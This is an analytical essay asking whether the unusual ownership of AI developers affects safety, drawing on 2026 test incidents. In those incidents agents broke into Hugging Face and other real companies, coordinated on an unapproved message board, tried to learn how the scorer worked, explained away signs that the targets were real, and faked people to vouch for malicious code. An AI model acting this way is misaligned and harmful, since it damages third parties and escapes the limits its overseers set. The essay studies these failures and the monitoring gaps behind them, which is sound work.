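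The revision gives some reason to doubt that the Trust will hold Anthropic to its promises. The Trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors in the same month. Under the previous version of the policy, the board had to consult the Trust about changes but didn't need its consent. Because the trustees' deliberations are private, outsiders can't tell whether they tried to keep the pledge and failed or agreed that it no longer made sense.

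Weiss's account of informal control fits both possibilities. He argues that even trustees who care only about the public may give in if they think their company will otherwise fail. In this case the pressure came from competitors, and changing who holds the votes inside Anthropic can't remove it. Even without the pledge, Anthropic could still pause training. Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training in 2026 after incidents involving their AI agents.

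### Is the legal form worth having?

Weiss concludes that regulators should be sceptical of these structures and look at who actually holds power in each company. He considers many of the supposed benefits redundant because the directors of an ordinary Delaware company can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly say it will pay off in the long run. He also warns that unusual rules may put off investors and staff, leaving a careful company with less money to develop AI responsibly. Anthropic's listing counts against that warning, since investors bought more than $100 billion of shares in a company they can't control. Less famous companies might find it harder to attract investors on those terms.

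Defenders can point to the charitable foundations that have long controlled large businesses in parts of Europe. Research summarised in the *Harvard Law Review* chapter suggests that these businesses do reasonably well financially and can resist pressure for short-term profit. They seem to work best when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers and think of themselves as the company's owners. OpenAI's overlapping boards don't fit that description well. Anthropic's trustees are more separate, but their one-year terms may be too short for them to feel like owners.

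The structures have also changed repeatedly. The founders' 50.1% vote was new in 2026, and The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes it as a way to protect them from outside shareholders. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, when most of the founders have gone, their special share will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms. A hostile buyer would then need several years to replace the board, but removing directors who were careless about safety would also take longer.

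### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade developers from A to F. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI and Meta got a D. No company scored above a D for "existential safety", which covers plans to keep control of AI systems much more capable than today's.

The two developers with unusual structures scored highest, but this is poor evidence that the structures made them safer. The Index grades practices, such as how companies test their models, what they publish and whether they have written safety policies. It doesn't measure accidents. Even counts of real injuries can mislead, as BP's injury figures at Texas City did by looking good before the explosion.

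The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index can't show whether ownership affects a company's safety practices. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic worried about AI risk from the start, which could explain both their companies' legal forms and their safety testing. The Institute also includes each company's legal structure in the evidence it gives the graders, so a company can improve its grade by having a trust or a foundation, even if that body never stops a dangerous release.

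## The 2026 AI agent incidents compared by type of owner

The AI Safety Index grades developers' practices, but incidents in 2026 also allow a comparison of accidents. During tests, AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a browser or a command line, broke into the computers of companies that were not involved in the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with unusual legal structures, had such incidents, and so did Meta and Google, whose founders hold much of the voting power.

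### What the agents reached

The largest incident started inside OpenAI. In July the company was running ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI (2026), they also used four accounts on four other services and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

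METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' records. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had never approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Most of them already had the answer to their exercise but wrongly reasoned that the scorer would check how they had got it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the attack didn't improve their scores.

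OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found in 141,006 test runs:

- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model went on to enter that company's infrastructure.
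- An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The search missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September.

Other incidents involved OpenAI's agents at the Australian Medicare portal in June and a Meta model in August. In September, Google confirmed an incident involving its Gemini model and three companies during a test in May. The table lists the main incidents that happened during tests.

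| Developer | Ownership form | When it happened and how it became public | Who ran or built the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | Public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit | July; OpenAI's post of 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported a breach | OpenAI |
| OpenAI (a real website) | As above | July; OpenAI's post of 4 August | Irregular |
| Anthropic (three incidents) | Public benefit corporation with a trust that elects most directors | From April; Anthropic's post of 30 July | Anthropic, with Irregular |
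| Anthropic (fourth incident) | As above | January; Anthropic's post of 9 September | Anthropic, with Irregular |
| Meta | Listed company controlled by its founder | August | Irregular involved |
| Google | Part of a listed company whose founders hold about half the votes | May; Google confirmed it in September | Irregular involved |

### One testing firm, four developers

Irregular, which appears in all but one row of the table, is a private firm that builds and runs security tests for AI developers. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by Irregular. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Irregular also uncovered a case in which OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of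 OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes how closely this resembles Anthropic's case.

Four developers with four different ownership structures had incidents in tests involving the same supplier, which suggests looking first at that supplier and at how its customers checked its work. If a supplier makes the same mistake for several customers, their incidents are not independent evidence about the effect of ownership.

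The developers still share the blame. A source told Axios that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had a different idea of how the tests would run. Anthropic also attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Railtrack had the same problem with its maintenance contractor before the Hatfield derailment. A trust or foundation at the top of a company does little to prevent this kind of failure unless somebody checks the supplier.

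The Hugging Face incident is the important exception, because OpenAI ran that test itself.

### A government body had an incident too

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models from several developers. In July it ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across ten of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A volunteer who maintained the project rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

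These tests are valuable because AISI published the number of runs, so it is possible to calculate a rate.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to this behaviour and the runs were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity, so the nine runs with Mythos 5 may amount to only one or two separate events.

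Even a reliable difference between these two models would be weak evidence about the effect of ownership, because OpenAI and Anthropic have similar legal structures. AISI would have to publish the same figures for models from Meta, Google and xAI before anyone could use them to test whether founder control matters.

AISI has no shareholders and no product to release, yet it made several of the same mistakes as the companies. It had deliberately opened the internet connection and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, but it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no legitimate solution. AISI had judged the open connection an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. As at NASA, staff had no profit motive but still carried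 on with something that had been safe so far.

### Why the counts can't rank the owners

The ranking of developers depends on whether one counts incidents or the agents involved. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in its own tests, more than any other developer in the table. Those incidents involved seven runs in total, whereas about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face.

Incident rates per run are also hard to compare. Anthropic's first search found six affected runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The rate for Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise was about one in five, nearly 5,000 times as high. Most of that gap probably comes from differences between the tests rather than the models, because Anthropic's figure covers several models and many of its runs may have had no working internet connection. A developer that runs many easy, well-sealed tests will have a low rate regardless of who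 owns it.

Changes within one company also make a large difference, even when the owner stays the same. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

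A developer that searches hard also finds more incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed the break-ins, so the public would probably not have heard of them if Anthropic hadn't looked. Anthropic missed the January incident in its first search, then scanned roughly 481 million records without finding anything else as serious. The table lists no incident from xAI, but that means little unless we know how many tests xAI ran and how carefully it checked them. The same problem affects incident reports from reactors and railways.

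### System accidents or ordinary mistakes?

Anthropic's incidents look like component failure accidents. Someone left a connection open, the instructions were wrong about it, nobody told Claude which systems were off limits, and nobody watched the runs as they happened. Several failures combined, as they do in a system accident, but anyone could foresee what might happen if a model trying to break into computers has an open internet connection. Anthropic lists checking the connections beforehand among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

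In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, because Claude had "believed" that the real systems were part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation in September, and its later assessment was that the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and were reckless in pursuing their task. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

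This makes the incidents more worrying but doesn't make them system accidents. Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both faults in earlier models, so the company knew about the weakness. It still thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly sealed.

The Hugging Face incident is a better example of interactive complexity. OpenAI gave its agents access to a shared server so that they could install software, and the agents used it as a message board. OpenAI thinks they did this partly because it had trained models to work in teams on other tasks. Some of the exercises also had no known solution. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. The server, the training method and the faulty exercises affected each other in a way that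 nobody seems to have planned for, which is what Perrow meant by interactive complexity.

But by July OpenAI had had several warnings:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using such a board, but the people on call advised that the test didn't have to stop.
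- On 4 July the agents' activity put the server out of action. OpenAI removed the access it knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

Agents had set up a new board by the next day. The first message board, in May, may have been a surprise that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. The attack on Hugging Face two months later was preventable, because it was a more serious version of something OpenAI's staff had already seen. Perrow didn't count Challenger or Chernobyl as true system accidents, and he would probably have excluded the Hugging Face attack for the same reason.

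OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although other staff had seen it. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA. OpenAI had software that scans agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

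### Are AI laboratories still loosely coupled?

Researchers had applied normal accident theory to AI long before these incidents. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) cite Maas (2018) and Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) for the claim that severe incidents are inevitable over time in complex systems such as general-purpose AI. They conclude that if audits before release can't catch everything, governments need a way to learn from what goes wrong afterwards.

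That conclusion is sensible, but the claim goes further than Perrow's theory, under which only system accidents are inevitable, and only where a system is tightly coupled as well as complex. His chart would put AI laboratories, as research and development firms, among the loosely coupled organisations.

An AI agent, unlike a reactor core, stops as soon as someone shuts it down. AISI ended all of its runs within an hour of the first alert, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of a problem. Delaying a test for a week also does no physical damage.

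The agents are much more tightly coupled, at least when they can communicate. Suppose 1,200 agents work separately, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way onto the internet. On average, about one gets out. If they share what they learn, there is about a 70% chance (1 − 0.999^1,200) that at least one finds a way and all the others can follow. More than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message. Damage outside the laboratory can also spread after a run has ended. Mythos 5's package was available for only about an hour, and 15 systems ran it.

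Slack also doesn't help if nobody knows there is a problem. AISI's agents were active for up to three days before the alert, and OpenAI's were active for eleven days between the new message board and the alert of 19 July. OpenAI now expects staff to respond to the most severe alerts more as a control room would than a research department, by pausing the activity behind an alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

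Production pressure can use up slack too. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring 2026 it was producing training exercises faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes to them for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or loopholes that let a model cheat. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises with such loopholes, the model became willing to break out of simulated test environments and attack simulated companies. So haste in preparing the exercises could plausibly have contributed to the real incidents, as Anthropic suspects.

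An AI laboratory's place on Perrow's chart therefore depends partly on how it is managed. A laboratory is still loosely coupled if its agents can't reach each other and someone watches every run, but it moves closer to nuclear reactors, which Perrow classed as tightly coupled, if thousands of agents share a server that nobody watches.

### Who paused, and for how long?

The effect of ownership might be easier to see in how developers respond to an incident than in how many they have. A pause costs money and delays work, so an owner under less pressure to make a profit should find it easier to order one.

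OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported OpenAI's announcement on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. On 26 August OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, and the company said its response had caused significant costs and delays. It had also locked away the internal model mainly responsible. In a separate update, OpenAI said a significant number of training and test runs for Astra, its next model, would remain paused until they met stricter security rules.

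Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and stopped the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed by 31 August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports these pauses alongside OpenAI's and notes that Anthropic repeated its call for the whole industry to pace its work.

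The pauses are some evidence that these companies will give up progress for safety, at least for a few weeks. Anthropic paused even though it had dropped its pause pledge five months earlier.

It is harder to credit the companies' legal structures. OpenAI says it regularly briefed its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, on the new security controls. But it describes the training pause as the company's own decision, not an order from the committee. OpenAI also had other reasons to act that an ordinary company would have shared. Astra's hacking abilities called for stricter security anyway, and a second break-in so soon after the first could have brought lawsuits or new regulation.

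The lengths of the pauses aren't directly comparable either, because OpenAI had the larger incident and also had to repair a failure in its own infrastructure. A fair test of ownership would compare developers that had similar incidents. The Irregular cases come close, since four developers had trouble with the same supplier. Researchers could ask each one which tests it stopped, for how long, and who made the decision.

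### How quickly did they tell anyone?

AISI, a government body, took slightly longer to inform the public than the companies OpenAI and Anthropic did, but the differences are too small to matter. OpenAI published its first account two days after the alert of 19 July. Anthropic took six days. It found its first three incidents on 24 July, told the affected organisations it could reach on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. AISI took seven days, from 28 July to 4 August.

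The delay before discovery was far longer. Anthropic's April incident went unnoticed for about three months and its January incident for about seven. Google's confirmation came about four months after its test. OpenAI's first account was prompt only if counted from July, because its staff had seen related behaviour in late May. Hugging Face had also found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet for long. Anthropic had more choice about whether to disclose, because the organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything.

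Prompt accounts can be incomplete, and the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic both left out something embarrassing. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The fuller report of 26 August, summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. Anthropic's first account was also more favourable to the company than its second. To their credit, both companies corrected the record themselves.

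This is a good reason to want outside investigators. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They saw more than a thousand full records of what the agents had done. But their work mostly covered one week in July, and it excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's handling of the warnings. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that it weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in when it drafted the report.

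The outside investigation provides good evidence about what the agents did but almost none about why managers let the tests continue. The Columbia investigators, by contrast, examined NASA's management as well as the foam that struck the shuttle.

Anthropic's agreement with METR looks broader. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, it covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and it allows employees to share confidential information. AISI also planned a review by METR, so one small organisation would be investigating two companies and a government body that it needs to stay on good terms with. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thinks a full investigation could take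 weeks or months.

### What developers have to report

Most of these disclosures were the companies' own choice in both timing and detail. Wei and Heim count only four jurisdictions that had adopted reporting rules specifically for general-purpose AI by November 2025:

| Jurisdiction | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| China | Companies must report illegal content to the government and give users a way to report problems |
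| European Union | Companies must report "serious incidents" to national regulators once this part of the AI Act is in force |
| California | Developers of the most capable models must report certain safety and security incidents to the state, which also runs a hotline for the public |
| South Korea | A reporting rule of its own |

New York will join them when its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the legal news site Mondaq.

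The rules apply to developers of any legal form, which helps in comparing owners. But China's rule is mainly about content, so a break-in during a test might not count. As of July 2025, there was also no agreed definition of an AI "incident". Wei and Heim include near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, which would probably include OpenAI's message board in May. Under a rule that covers only actual harm, a regulator might have heard nothing until July.

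Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and health care. They found that few systems work well for both learning and punishment, because people who fear a fine are less willing to report their own mistakes. Aviation solves this with more than one system. Pilots and other staff can report problems confidentially to NASA, which can't penalise them because it doesn't regulate airlines. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate body with no regulatory powers, investigates accidents. METR has a similar role in AI, but it needs the companies' permission.

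Who has to report also matters. In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) describe a study of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife. An estimated 91% of collisions reached the American aviation regulator's records. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. In the AI incidents, the developer, the testing firm and the victim each knew different things. Hugging Face noticed its intruders before OpenAI did, while two of Anthropic's victims noticed nothing. A rule that covers only developers would leave out Irregular, the only company in a position to see the same mistake at four developers.
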